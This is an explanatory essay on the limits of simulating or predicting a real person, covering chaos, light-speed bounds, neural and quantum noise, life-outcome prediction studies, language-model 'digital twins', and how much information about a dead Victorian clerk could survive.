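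Chaos can help a simulator match historical records. Because small changes have large effects, it can steer a simulation with very small interventions if it makes them early enough. AI Impacts makes a related point about real weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, though steering it would require daily adjustments. A simulator has far more control. To make it rain on a day when Pell's letter mentions rain, it could alter the air over the Atlantic a week or two earlier by less than any instrument of 1850 could detect. It could then do the same for the next letter. This would take much less computation than rerunning history until the weather matched the letters. But many different interventions would produce the rain, and each leads to a different history between the letters.

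That ambiguity prevents an exact reconstruction. The simulator needs enough information to choose the one path that occurred, and it must keep getting more at least as fast as chaos adds uncertainty. Six letters and a census entry contain about 81,000 bits. Spread over a single year, that is about 220 bits a day, less than the thousand weather patterns alone would need, and very few of those bits concern the weather. Chaos therefore rules out an exact replay of Pell's world from the records he left, though not of a world where enough instruments had recorded everything that mattered as it happened.

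## How much of the surroundings must be modelled to predict one real person?

Suppose a simulator had a perfect copy of Edward Pell's brain as it was one Monday morning in May 1850. At breakfast, the simulated Pell opens a letter. The program could make up the letter's contents and the simulation would still be believable. But suppose the real letter said that Pell's father was dying, and the real Pell caught the next train home. If the invented letter says that his sister has a new hat, the simulated Pell goes to the office instead, and the two lives diverge even though the brains started out identical.

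An exact reconstruction and a prediction about a living person therefore both need outside inputs that are true as well as plausible. Only the details the person would respond to have to be true. Pell probably wouldn't care about the shade of the ink, but shaky handwriting might worry him.

A person's true inputs have causes, which the simulator may have to model too. Ćirković and Cvetićanin's *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice* discusses a scenario in which tiny beings predict every particle in a person's body 24 hours ahead. The state of the person's bed depends on what he did the previous evening, which depended partly on his dinner, which depended on a cook. Astronomers could ignore such chains when they predicted the planets' orbits, because other stars are at least ten thousand times further away than the planets are from one another, but the things that affect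 a person are often within arm's reach.

### The strict limit

Nothing travels faster than light, so anything that affects a person within a given time must start no farther away than light travels in that time. To predict the person exactly, you need the starting state of everything within that distance, including light already crossing the region. For ten seconds, the distance is 3 million kilometres, about eight times the distance to the Moon. For a day, it is about 170 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, far beyond the planets. For 50 years, it is 50 light-years, a region containing about two thousand stars.

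Nobody on Earth could collect all this in time to make a forecast. Ćirković and Cvetićanin point out that data from the edge of the 24-hour region take 24 hours to arrive, which leaves no time for calculation. Starting earlier means working with less data. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025) gives the example of a huge electromagnetic pulse, already on its way, that would kill everything on Earth in two days, and that we could not know about in time to predict. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can be certain what anyone will do in the next minute.

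Any light that could have affected Pell reached the Earth long ago, so the delay doesn't hinder anyone reconstructing him. But hardly anyone recorded that light.

### Most distant events make no difference

The landlady can predict her lodger's departure from his timetable without knowing anything about Neptune. Physicists also ignore weak outside influences when they treat a system as effectively isolated. According to *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), they can draw a boundary far enough out that whatever crosses it has only small effects. No boundary can keep out neutrinos or gravitational waves, but these are too weak to matter for most purposes.

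Many differences that reach Pell soon shrink. A cold gust in the street barely changes the temperature of his bedroom, and his body keeps his brain at about 37°C anyway. If he wakes two minutes late, he can walk faster and still reach the office at nine.

In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel argued that even a tiny, very distant mass makes the paths of individual gas molecules unpredictable. In the usual version of his example, a gram of matter on Sirius moves by a centimetre. The resulting change in gravity takes over eight years to reach the Earth. *Entropy?* (2017) recounts that it then disrupts the paths of molecules in a sample of gas within a few collisions.

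The physicist Michael Berry later calculated how few collisions such a disturbance needs. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats the calculation for a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy. He treats air molecules as hard balls of radius R, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, that travel an average distance l, about 10⁻⁷ metres, between collisions. A molecule that hits another slightly off-centre leaves at a slightly different angle. It then travels a long way for its size, so it hits the next one much further off-centre. Each collision multiplies the error by l/R, or about 1,000. After M collisions, the error in the molecule's direction is

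Δθ_M ≈ (l/R)^M Δθ₁

where Δθ₁ is the error at the start. When the butterfly moves its wing by a centimetre, Δθ₁ is about 10⁻⁹⁰. Since 1,000³⁰ is 10⁹⁰, the molecule's direction is completely uncertain after about 30 collisions, or 30 billionths of a second. Uncertainty about the position of one electron at the edge of the visible universe has the same effect after about 50 collisions by Palmer's reckoning, or 60 according to a teaching note by Hammett.

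This calculation uses the whole change in gravity, but a pull that moved every molecule equally would not affect their collisions. Only the difference between the pulls on neighbouring molecules does. For the butterfly, that difference is about 10²⁹ times smaller than the whole pull, but the disturbance needs only about ten more collisions to grow to the same size.

According to io9's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, Berry also found that after six or seven collisions a billiard ball's path depends on the gravity of the people standing around the table. A rough calculation supports this. A 60-kilogram person a metre away pulls a ball about two billionths of a metre off course in one second. If the balls are nearly a metre apart, each collision multiplies the error by about 30, so after five collisions it is about five centimetres, almost the width of a ball.

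### When do these differences reach people?

Changing the path of every molecule in a room need not change anything a person would notice. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* examines whether moving one atom by a ten-billionth of a metre, in a metre-wide box of about 6 × 10²³ argon atoms, could change which half of the box holds more atoms 20 seconds later. The atoms' paths will change, but the balance between the halves also depends on faint sound waves, which last much longer than any atom's direction of travel. Even if the balance did tip, the halves would typically differ by only about one part in a trillion, so anyone measuring the pressure would get the same reading.

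A molecular difference affects people only if something amplifies it. Lottery machines, Geiger counters and the race between sperm to fertilise an egg all do this. The weather may too, within a couple of weeks by Palmer's estimate, if friction doesn't wipe out the disturbance first. Even then, as Hammett notes, a butterfly's wingbeat can't make it snow in New York in July. It might move the rain from the 30th to the 28th, which matters for planning a wedding but not for estimating annual umbrella sales.

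Palmer suggests that the calculation could also apply to molecules in a person's brain, and that the effect could change the person's decisions. The calculation shows that the molecules' paths are unpredictable, but not that enough of them would change together to make a neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't, or that one extra firing would alter a decision. A changed decision seems most likely when the person is almost evenly torn between two options.

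If a simulation depended on the exact paths of molecules, its builders could try to include the source of every disturbance. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) describes how a model of a gas in a box can be extended to include the box, then its surroundings, and eventually the whole universe, including the computer itself. Palmer points out that electrons moving in the computer's chips would disturb the molecules being predicted, so the program would have to represent its own calculation. An exact reconstruction of Pell is therefore possible only if what he thought and did depended on something coarser than the paths of molecules.

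### Could the detail fade with distance?

Cannell thinks a simulator could model people's brains in fine detail and the rest of the world more coarsely the further it is from any observer. He accepts that a butterfly could in theory change history, but argues that the same computing would achieve far more if used for modelling brains. The simulator would add fine detail elsewhere only where something amplifies small events, such as where a scientist is watching a single particle.

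The objection is that small errors in the coarsely modelled parts can still change what happens to people. For example, a slight difference in the air could send a child's rubber ball into the road after several bounces. If she runs after it and a car hits her, the lives of everyone who would have known her change too.

Distance is also a poor guide to what must be modelled. In September 1859 a storm on the Sun, 150 million kilometres away, disrupted telegraph lines in Europe and North America. A fly on a nearby windowsill probably made no difference to a solicitor's clerk in London, but the financial panic that spread there from the United States in 1857 could have put him out of work.

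Cannell replies that random events tend to balance out over many runs, and he grants that history cannot be recreated exactly. His scheme therefore suits a typical simulation well. It could also help with record-matching, because the simulator can correct the coarse parts whenever they contradict a record. To predict one real person, the simulator should model each thing in more detail the more strongly it will affect that person, but may not know how strong the effect is until the simulation has run.

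### Recording the inputs instead

If someone had recorded everything that reached Pell's senses, the simulator could play the recording to the simulated brain and leave out London. At Bostrom's maximum of 10⁸ bits per second, sensory input comes to 750 megabytes a minute, about a terabyte a day, and about 20 petabytes (1.6 × 10¹⁷ bits) over fifty years. Storing that much data would be far easier than modelling a city, and compression could shrink it considerably.

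Besides sights and sounds, the recording would need to include gin, fever and lack of sleep, because these change how a brain works. Alternatively, the simulator could use a model of Pell's body to calculate them from what he ate and drank and the diseases he caught.

A recording also matches only what the real Pell did. If he turned left at the corner and the simulated Pell turns right, the simulated Pell still sees the street on the left. If the simulated Pell asks his landlady about the rent, he may hear her answer a question about the coal. However, the recording also contains the sound of Pell's own voice and the sight of his own hands. The simulator could compare these with what the simulated Pell did and correct him before the difference grew, much as meteorologists use barometer readings to correct a simulated atmosphere.

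Nobody made such a recording of Pell or can make one of the future. Without it, the simulator has to infer the inputs, and many of the important ones come from other people. If Pell dealt regularly with 100 people, and each of them with 100 others, two steps would include up to 10,000 people, and a third could include much of London.

Sometimes less of the surroundings must be modelled. In Ćirković and Cvetićanin's story, the tiny beings predict a jury's verdict. Most of what each juror hears during the deliberations comes from the other eleven, so nobody could predict one juror reliably without modelling the rest. Ćirković and Cvetićanin see no reason why a bigger task of the same kind should necessarily be beyond a sufficiently advanced machine, though the prosecution might argue that it makes the forecast unreliable. Their view seems right about the computing, and a closed jury room keeps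 out most other influences, but finding out the state of twelve brains would be harder.

### A minute, a day and a career

Ruth Adler is a fictional paralegal in present-day London. The table shows what a useful prediction of her behaviour would require over three periods.

| Prediction | What to model | Granularity | What limits accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she chooses tea or coffee in the next minute | Ruth, the office kitchen and the colleague who is asking | Her habits, or her neurons if she has no clear preference | Noise in her brain if the choice is close, and interruptions |
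| Her schedule tomorrow | Her diary, household, colleagues, clients and train line | Appointments and routines, to within a few minutes | Illness, cancelled trains and other people's changes of plan |
| Her career over 40 years | Her abilities and aims, her family, likely employers, the legal profession and the economy | Individual detail for Ruth and a few people close to her, and statistics for everyone else | Chance meetings, health, recessions and new technology |

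A model of the kitchen would usually be enough to predict which drink Ruth chooses, even though light from as far as 18 million kilometres away could reach her in the minute before she chooses. If she has ordered coffee every morning for six years, even a model of her brain may be unnecessary.

Her schedule is harder to predict because it contains more events. If there are ten and the model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it has about a 60 per cent chance of getting the whole day right. In reality the events are linked, so a cancelled train at eight could spoil the forecast for the entire morning, although a fixed meeting at two might put her back on schedule.

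Predicting Ruth's career means modelling more of the world, but in less detail. The time of tomorrow's train helps predict her schedule for the day but is almost useless for predicting where she will work in 2050. It would matter if she met her future business partner on that train, but no one could identify that journey in advance. A forecaster can reasonably estimate her chance of still working in law at 50, but naming her employer that year would require predicting the decisions of many people she has never met, some of whom are still at school.

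### What would she do, and what will happen to her?

Some predictions are conditional, such as whether Ruth would accept a transfer to Leeds if her firm offered her one with a 20 per cent pay rise. The question already includes the most important input, the offer, so the model doesn't need to predict whether the firm will ever make it. The model does need to represent Ruth, what she knows about Leeds and perhaps how her family would react.

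An unconditional prediction of what a person will do depends on their surroundings as well as on the person. Suppose a model of Ruth gives a 90 per cent chance that she would accept an offer from her employer to move to Leeds, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the firm makes the offer in the next five years. The chance that she moves to Leeds in this way is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent. If a perfect model of Ruth showed that she was certain to accept, the chance would rise only to 5 per cent. Learning that the firm had already decided to make the offer would raise it from 4.5 to 90 per cent. Studying Ruth's employer may therefore improve the prediction more than scanning her brain would.

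Conditional predictions still depend on the surroundings to some extent. Ruth might turn down a transfer that looked like a favour but accept the same one if the London office were about to close. A prediction can also go out of date. A model of Ruth's brain today might show how she would respond to an offer this afternoon, but to show how she would respond in three years, it would also have to predict her experiences until then. Someone would have to make her the offer to find out whether the model was right.

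## How predictable are human beings?

Even if a simulator knew exactly what offer Ruth Adler's firm would make her, and when, her reply would still depend on her brain. Neurons signal to one another by firing spikes, which are voltage pulses that last about a millisecond. If one spike more or less could change her reply, predicting it would take extraordinarily detailed knowledge of her brain. A much rougher model would be enough if her brain averages out such differences.

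### One extra spike

Biologists have found chaos in many small pieces of nervous system. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes a lobster neuron that can switch between regular and chaotic firing, and a group of connected guinea pig neurons in which errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. When experimenters flash a light slowly at a salamander larva, its retina responds the same way each time. Above 9 flashes a second, the retina alternates between two responses. Above 12, its responses repeat every four flashes, and above 15 they are chaotic.

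The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is weaker. Each electrode on the scalp picks up signals from millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. The chaos is clear during epileptic seizures, when errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons*, a 2025 preprint, reports signs of chaos in recordings from over 1,800 neurons in people doing a memory task, though chaos is hard to separate from noise there too.

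London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured the effect of adding one spike to a neuron in the part of a living rat's cortex that handles touch from its whiskers. The extra spike produced about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. They calculate that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, unrelated to anything the rat senses. They conclude that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, in which the number of spikes over a period carries the information and the exact timing of each spike matters little. If so, Ruth's spikes could be chaotic and her behaviour fairly steady, just as the pressure of a gas is steady although its molecules are unpredictable.

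In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons. They ran the model twice from the same saved state, with different random noise each time. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs was more than half the difference between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the researchers could detect no trace of the shared start. Much of the noise came from synapses, which often fail to pass on a signal. When the researchers made the noise identical in both runs and added one spike to one of them, the runs still diverged, but more slowly.

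However, the number of spikes each neuron fired varied much less than if the neurons had fired at random. A weak signal from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, could also briefly make the timing of spikes reliable to the millisecond. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reported something similar in living mice. More than 70 per cent of the recorded spikes came within milliseconds of a whisker touching something, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Sensory input may therefore help to keep a simulated brain in step with the original, provided it matches what the original received.

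The effect of an extra spike can also fade. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* describes this using the branching ratio, the average number of further spikes that each spike triggers. If the ratio is 0.9, one extra spike leads on average to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten including the first. The disturbance eventually dies out unless the ratio is above 1. A ratio of 28 would set the whole cortex firing almost at once, so something must cancel most of the spikes that London and colleagues counted. Inhibitory neurons, which suppress firing in others, presumably do this. But even after the total number of spikes has returned to normal, later spikes may come at different times from those in an undisturbed brain.

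### Do small differences reach behaviour?

A few neurons can affect what an animal does. According to *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, mice can detect the activation of about 14 cortical neurons, each firing around ten spikes. In rats, stimulating a single cell can influence behaviour. Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks*, call this highly surprising if only averages over large populations carry information. They could reproduce the rats' detection rates in a simulated network if the readout of its activity gave slightly more weight to certain neurons, a bias they suggest comes from training. A small difference in neural activity can therefore affect behaviour in an animal trained to detect it. It is much less clear how often this happens when people make ordinary decisions.

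Nobody knows whether small differences between molecules in the brain can grow until they change a person's decisions. AI Impacts thinks this is likely for at least some important part of the brain, some of the time. If the brain has a level comparable to a computer's bits, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume, differences below that level would average out before they could affect decisions.

Heninger and Johnson argue that software copying a brain can represent each neuron by a few numbers only if the neuron's finer details average out. If the neuron is chaotic in a way that affects behaviour, the software may have to represent the neuron's proteins. If a protein amplifies still smaller differences, the software may need a quantum calculation of the protein's atoms. Either would take far more computing than a model of neurons and synapses.

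Whether a simulator has to model the finer details depends on the standard the simulation must meet. If those details only add noise, a model of Ruth's neurons with suitable random noise would behave as she might have behaved, which is enough for a believable simulation. It wouldn't reproduce what she actually did, and adding her proteins to the model would help only if someone had measured them. If the statistics of the chaos change unpredictably, no fixed kind of noise would imitate them, and Heninger and Johnson's argument becomes more worrying for the lower standards.

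AI Impacts also claims that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second, in whatever ways the brain is chaotic. This confuses the time an error takes to double with the time over which the brain can be predicted. If errors doubled every 0.4 seconds, an error of one part in a million would take about eight seconds to grow as large as the quantity being predicted. Fresh noise at the synapses would shorten that, and the 0.4-second figure comes from seizures, so we can't conclude much from either number about Ruth on an ordinary morning. AI Impacts accepts that people are partly predictable, and suggests that rules of thumb may work better than a detailed brain model over longer periods, just as climate records predict the weather better than a forecast does more than ten days ahead.

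### Is a coin toss a quantum event?

Quantum physics may limit prediction in a way that no measurement could remove. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every successful practical use of probability ultimately describes quantum randomness. They treat objects as colliding balls and calculate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which ball will collide next. In billiards, it takes about eight. In air, the uncertainty is already about 18 times the radius of a molecule before the first collision, and in water it reaches that point within a single collision.

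The time at which a neuron sends a signal varies by about a millisecond. Albrecht and Phillips attribute this to ion channels, pores in the cell that open and close as molecules in the surrounding water jostle them. If the jostling is quantum in origin, so is the variation in timing. In their example of a coin toss, the hand moves at 5 metres per second and the flick adds another 5, which makes a one-centimetre coin spin about 640 times a second. Variation in the timing of the toss and the catch changes the flight time by about 0.7 milliseconds, in which the coin makes nearly half a turn. They conclude that quantum chance decides between heads and tails.

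Those numbers are strange for a coin toss, since a coin thrown at 10 metres per second would rise about five metres. At a more ordinary 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change the coin's rotation by only 3 per cent of a turn. The conclusion may still be right, because the force and angle of a toss also vary, but this calculation doesn't establish it. Albrecht and Phillips call it a plausibility argument.

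They also consider a challenge from the physicist Sean Carroll, who suggested betting on the millionth digit of pi, which no quantum event can alter. They reply that the bet is fair because nobody picked the digit with its value in mind, and that picking it involves noisy neurons. This reply preserves their claim, but it also shows how broadly they define quantum randomness.

If coin tosses are truly random, a simulator with perfect knowledge of the world in 1850 could not work out how a coin that Edward Pell tossed in 1851 landed. It would need some trace of the result.

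### Aaronson's freebits

Quantum randomness usually comes with known odds. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate its chance of decaying in the next hour. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) proposes that people may be unpredictable in a stronger sense. Even a being with all the information that physics allows it to collect might be unable to give the right probabilities for what a person will do. Aaronson calls this Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight.

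The unpredictability would come from what Aaronson calls freebits, which are quantum states that have survived unmeasured from the early universe and whose probabilities nothing in the known past determines. If one affected an ion channel in Ruth's brain, and her brain amplified the effect, her choice could depend on it. A scanner couldn't read her freebits in advance and leave them unchanged, because measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no machine can make a perfect copy of such a state either.

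Aaronson offers this as speculation. The proposal would fail if the brain turned out to have a level that, like a computer's bits, shielded behaviour from microscopic events, or if someone built a machine that reliably gave the right probabilities for people's choices.

One objection is that a superintelligence that knew nothing about a freebit could still assign equal probabilities to its possible values. The forum thread *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson* replies that the superintelligence would have no way to know that these probabilities were right. Slight errors in the probabilities for each of thousands of freebits could make the combined probabilities almost completely wrong.

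Another objection is that the weather might amplify freebits too, and nobody thinks the weather has free will. Aaronson answers that unpredictability may be necessary for freedom without being sufficient. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* questions whether it is even necessary, arguing that a toddler who says "no" to everything is completely predictable but is still exercising free will. A commenter in *Scott Aaronson on free will* notes that even if nobody can copy a human mind, people might still build minds that can be copied.

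The weakest part of the proposal is the freebits. There is no evidence that anything left over from the early universe affects human decisions, and ordinary noise in synapses might be enough to prevent exact prediction. Freebits would be less of a problem for reconstructing the dead than for predicting the living, because once Pell had made a choice, someone could have recorded the result.

Aaronson also discusses what he calls the advertiser objection, which is that advertisers and politicians already predict people well enough to make a living from it. He replies that predicting better than chance is very different from predicting everything correctly. Researchers have measured how much better than chance predictions of human behavior can be.

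### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The largest test of this kind for life outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of 4,242 American families with children born around 2000. Researchers had collected 12,942 variables on these families, at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The challenge covered six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Teams saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest.

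The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored the entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

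Those entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the same outcome. There is no retest figure to compare this with, because a child's life up to age 15 can't be repeated.

Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They distinguish two kinds of error. Better learning from more families could reduce the first kind, but the second would remain however well anyone analysed the same variables, because it comes from events after the age of 9 and from facts the questionnaires did not cover. A superintelligence with the same data might well reduce the first kind, but it could not deduce from a survey of a nine-year-old that her father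 would lose his job when she was 14.

### Replicas of living people

Language models have done better at predicting how people answer questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to GPT-4o and asked it to answer as that person would. They then compared the model's answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a personality test and several economic games.

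The participants answered everything again two weeks later. On the social survey, they gave the same answer as before about 81 per cent of the time, and the replicas matched the participants' first answers about 69 per cent of the time. The widely reported figure of 85 per cent is 69 divided by 81, not the share of answers the replicas got right. Replicas given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71 per cent on the same adjusted scale, so a two-hour interview helped considerably. It made no clear difference in the economic games, where the interview replicas scored 66 per cent.

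Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected answers to over 500 questions from 2,058 Americans for *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building such replicas. They used most of each person's answers to build a replica and tested it on the rest. On a measure that gave partial credit for near misses, random answers scored about 59 per cent, the replicas about 72 per cent, and the people themselves about 82 per cent when they repeated the questions. The replicas' score was 88 per cent of the people's, but their improvement over random answers was a little over half as large.

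*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested the replicas in 19 new studies, some with material nobody had tested before. The replicas got about 75 per cent of the maximum score for accuracy, but so did replicas built only from demographic facts. The average correlation between a replica's answers and its original's was about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Detailed personal information raised the correlation, so the replicas captured a little of how their originals differed from other people, but most of their accuracy came from predicting what people in general would say. The 82 per cent retest figure can't be used as a benchmark for these results because the questions were different.

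In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, to predict individual choices, using 160 psychology experiments in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur is given the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, and outputs probabilities for the next choice. On people whose data it had not been trained on, it did better in nearly every experiment than models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. On average, its score was equivalent to assigning a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the psychologists' models and 56 per cent for the same language model before this training. Binz and colleagues had no repeat sessions with the same people, so they could not compare these scores with how consistently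 people repeat their own choices.

### Why these scores are not limits

The three kinds of task are hard for different reasons. Survey questions are often about attitudes that have lasted for years and show up in the person's other answers. In an experiment, the researcher controls what the participant sees, offers a few options and predicts only the next few seconds. A life outcome depends on years of outside influences, including the decisions of people who were never in the data. A replica that could give all of Ruth's opinions on trade unions might be unable to predict whether her firm will still exist in six years.

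Retest consistency is a useful yardstick because a replica shouldn't be faulted for missing answers that the person wouldn't repeat either, but it isn't an upper limit on prediction. Suppose Ruth answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, and otherwise says "no" for no particular reason. Two of her answers will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, but someone who always predicts "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time. On Park and colleagues' scale, that predictor would score 110 per cent. If the occasional "no" had a cause, such as a bad night's sleep, a predictor who knew about it could do better still.

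Today's replicas are also based on very little information. The transcripts that Park and colleagues used average about 6,500 words, less than four times the length of Pell's six letters, and the model they used, GPT-4o, is now old. Nobody has tried to predict a person's choices from a full scan of their brain, because nobody can make one. A superintelligence might therefore do much better, but we can't tell from these scores how much of what the replicas fail to predict is chance.

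A working simulation of Ruth's brain would show how predictable her reply to the offer from Leeds is. Its operator could start a thousand copies from the same state, make each one the same offer, and vary only the noise in their synapses. If 990 accepted, that noise would leave little doubt about her reply. If 520 accepted, even the operator could predict her reply only slightly better than chance.

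## How much information about a dead person survives, and could the gaps be filled?

Edward Pell's brain decayed soon after he died, so nobody can scan it. A reconstruction would have to use his effects on other things, including paper, air and the people he knew. Physics suggests that traces of those effects still exist somewhere, but they may be impossible to collect.

### Burnt letters and escaped light

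Physicists generally think the fundamental laws of nature are reversible, which means that two different states of an isolated system never develop into the same later state. Suppose Pell burned a letter from his sister. The ash, smoke, heat and light must have differed in tiny ways from those any other letter would have produced. In principle, someone who knew the exact state of everything the fire had affected could therefore work out what she had written.

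Turchin and Chernyakov claim in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* that the universe never loses information, even in black holes. Many physicists agree about black holes, though no experiment has confirmed it. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, however, a measurement erases part of the earlier state. On the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, the information survives, but part of it is in branches that we can't observe.

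Reversibility preserves information, though some enthusiasts for resurrection wrongly credit the second law of thermodynamics. Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to us. As it rises, an orderly pattern, such as handwriting, turns into a vast number of faint relationships between particles. The second law therefore explains why nobody can read the information, even though those relationships still hold it.

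Burning a letter written on a five-gram sheet of paper produces about 10²³ molecules of carbon dioxide. Once they have mixed through the atmosphere, an ordinary breath contains about a dozen of them, ignoring any that plants and the sea have absorbed. These molecules are identical to all other carbon dioxide molecules, so a dozen of them can't be used to learn anything about the letter. The information is in how the positions and movements of all the molecules relate to one another and to the heat and light from the fire. Recovering it would require measuring a large share of them extremely precisely.

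Much of the heat and light has also left the planet. Light that left London in 1850 is now about 176 light-years away, and nothing we send can catch it. The Earth has also given off roughly 10⁴⁷ infrared photons as heat since then. In *Resurrection through simulation*, Cannell accepts that reversing the Earth's history would require the state of every atom on Earth and every photon that has left it, and he calls this "ridiculously impractical". Moravec's 1995 suggestion of tracing atomic events backward would need those photons too.

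Something in space might send a little of the light back. Turchin and Chernyakov mention black holes, since some light can travel around one and return. One of Cannell's readers suggests collecting light from the Earth that interstellar dust has scattered back, using a shell-shaped telescope around the Sun, 50 times as far out as the Earth.

Light that left the Earth in 1850 can reach us today only if something about 88 light-years away sent it back. Even in full sunshine, Pell reflected only about 10²⁰ photons per second, and an object the size of the Earth at that distance would catch about ten of them an hour. Dust would scatter those photons in all directions, along with direct sunlight about seven billion times as bright as all the light the Earth reflects. Even a perfect image of Pell would show him walking down the street but not what he was thinking about.

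### Counting what is missing

Suppose it takes X bits to specify a person, and the surviving evidence settles Y of them. About 2^(X−Y) different people would then fit the evidence. For example, if ten yes-or-no facts were enough to specify someone, and the records settled seven, eight people would fit. Evidence adds to Y only if it bears on the person and doesn't repeat what we already know.

*How many persons can there be* (Sandberg, 2012) estimates how many bits a future intelligence with unlimited computing power but limited information would need to specify a person's brain. If each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses is either strong or weak, recording their strengths takes 10¹⁵ bits. Recording which neurons connect takes about 23 times as many. Sandberg then supposes that two brains belong to the same person if 90 per cent of their connections match, but specifying a person would still take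 about 2 × 10¹⁶ bits.

Pell's six letters take up 80,000 bits in an ordinary text file, but English is so predictable that each character contains only about one bit of new information, so the letters add about 10,000 bits. If someone found his grave, or a stamp he had licked, his DNA might add 160 million bits, Sandberg's estimate of what distinguishes one person's genome from a standard one. The DNA would reveal a good deal about Pell's looks and perhaps something about his temperament, but nothing about what happened to him at school. His friends' memories of him were lost when they died, unless they wrote them down.

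Subtracting all this from 10¹⁵ makes almost no difference. The number of possible Pells who fit the evidence would have about 300 trillion digits.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a much lower estimate, calculating that people act and make choices at only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, 50 years of behaviour comes to about 2 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Their figure is controversial, partly because it leaves out much of what the brain does without our noticing, such as controlling muscles precisely. It also measures what people do, and many different brains could produce the same behaviour. Even at this low rate, Pell would have taken only 17 minutes to produce as much information as his letters contain.

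Ruth Adler, the present-day paralegal, will leave far more behind. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: Reanimating life*, Sandberg (2002) guesses that a photograph, an email or an official record might each determine about a million bits of a person's mental state, though he admits to "picking numbers from the air". One such record an hour for a lifetime would give 6 × 10¹¹ bits. Even that is less than a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁶ bits he allows for a mind at a single moment.

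Ruth could also record herself constantly. Turchin and Chernyakov expect a lifetime of audio, video and other personal data to take up tens of terabytes, or a few hundred trillion bits. Much of that data would describe things other than Ruth, such as the train in a video of her commute, so the total's closeness to 10¹⁵ is misleading. Sandberg thinks people take in information at least a thousand times faster than they reveal it. If Ruth revealed 10,000 useful bits every second, collecting the 2 × 10¹⁶ bits he requires would take over 63,000 years.

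| What the bits describe | Number of bits |
|---|---|
| Scores on five personality traits, to the nearest 1 per cent | 33 |
| Pell's six letters | 10⁴ |
| The distinctive part of one person's genome | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| What someone consciously learns in a lifetime, on a low estimate | 10⁹ |
| Fifty years of behaviour at 10 bits per second | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Evidence from one record an hour throughout a lifetime | 6 × 10¹¹ |
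| Whether each synapse is strong or weak | 10¹⁵ |
| Which neurons connect, if a tenth of the connections may differ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

### Are people similar enough to fill in the rest?

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, is more hopeful. He points out that human brains share much of their structure, so a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from limited information. He thinks it might in principle use extensive video and detailed brain images to get close to a copy that works the same way as the original.

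An example from Turchin shows how shared structure reduces X. Bob wants to recreate the name of his dead friend, John Smith. If he picks characters at random, he might get "jYY2№@11", and his chance of being right is less than one in 10³⁰. If he chooses from typical human names, Turchin puts the chance at about one in 10¹⁰. The number of missing bits falls from about 100 to 33, although Bob has learned nothing about John. The remaining 33 bits distinguish John from other people, so knowledge of people in general can't supply them.

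For a whole person, how small X could become depends on what has to match. Scores on the five main personality traits take only 33 bits, but Sandberg notes that two people with the same scores can have different languages, politics and memories. He also cites an estimate that people store only about 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, though he thinks this covers what we consciously learn and leaves out much of who we are.

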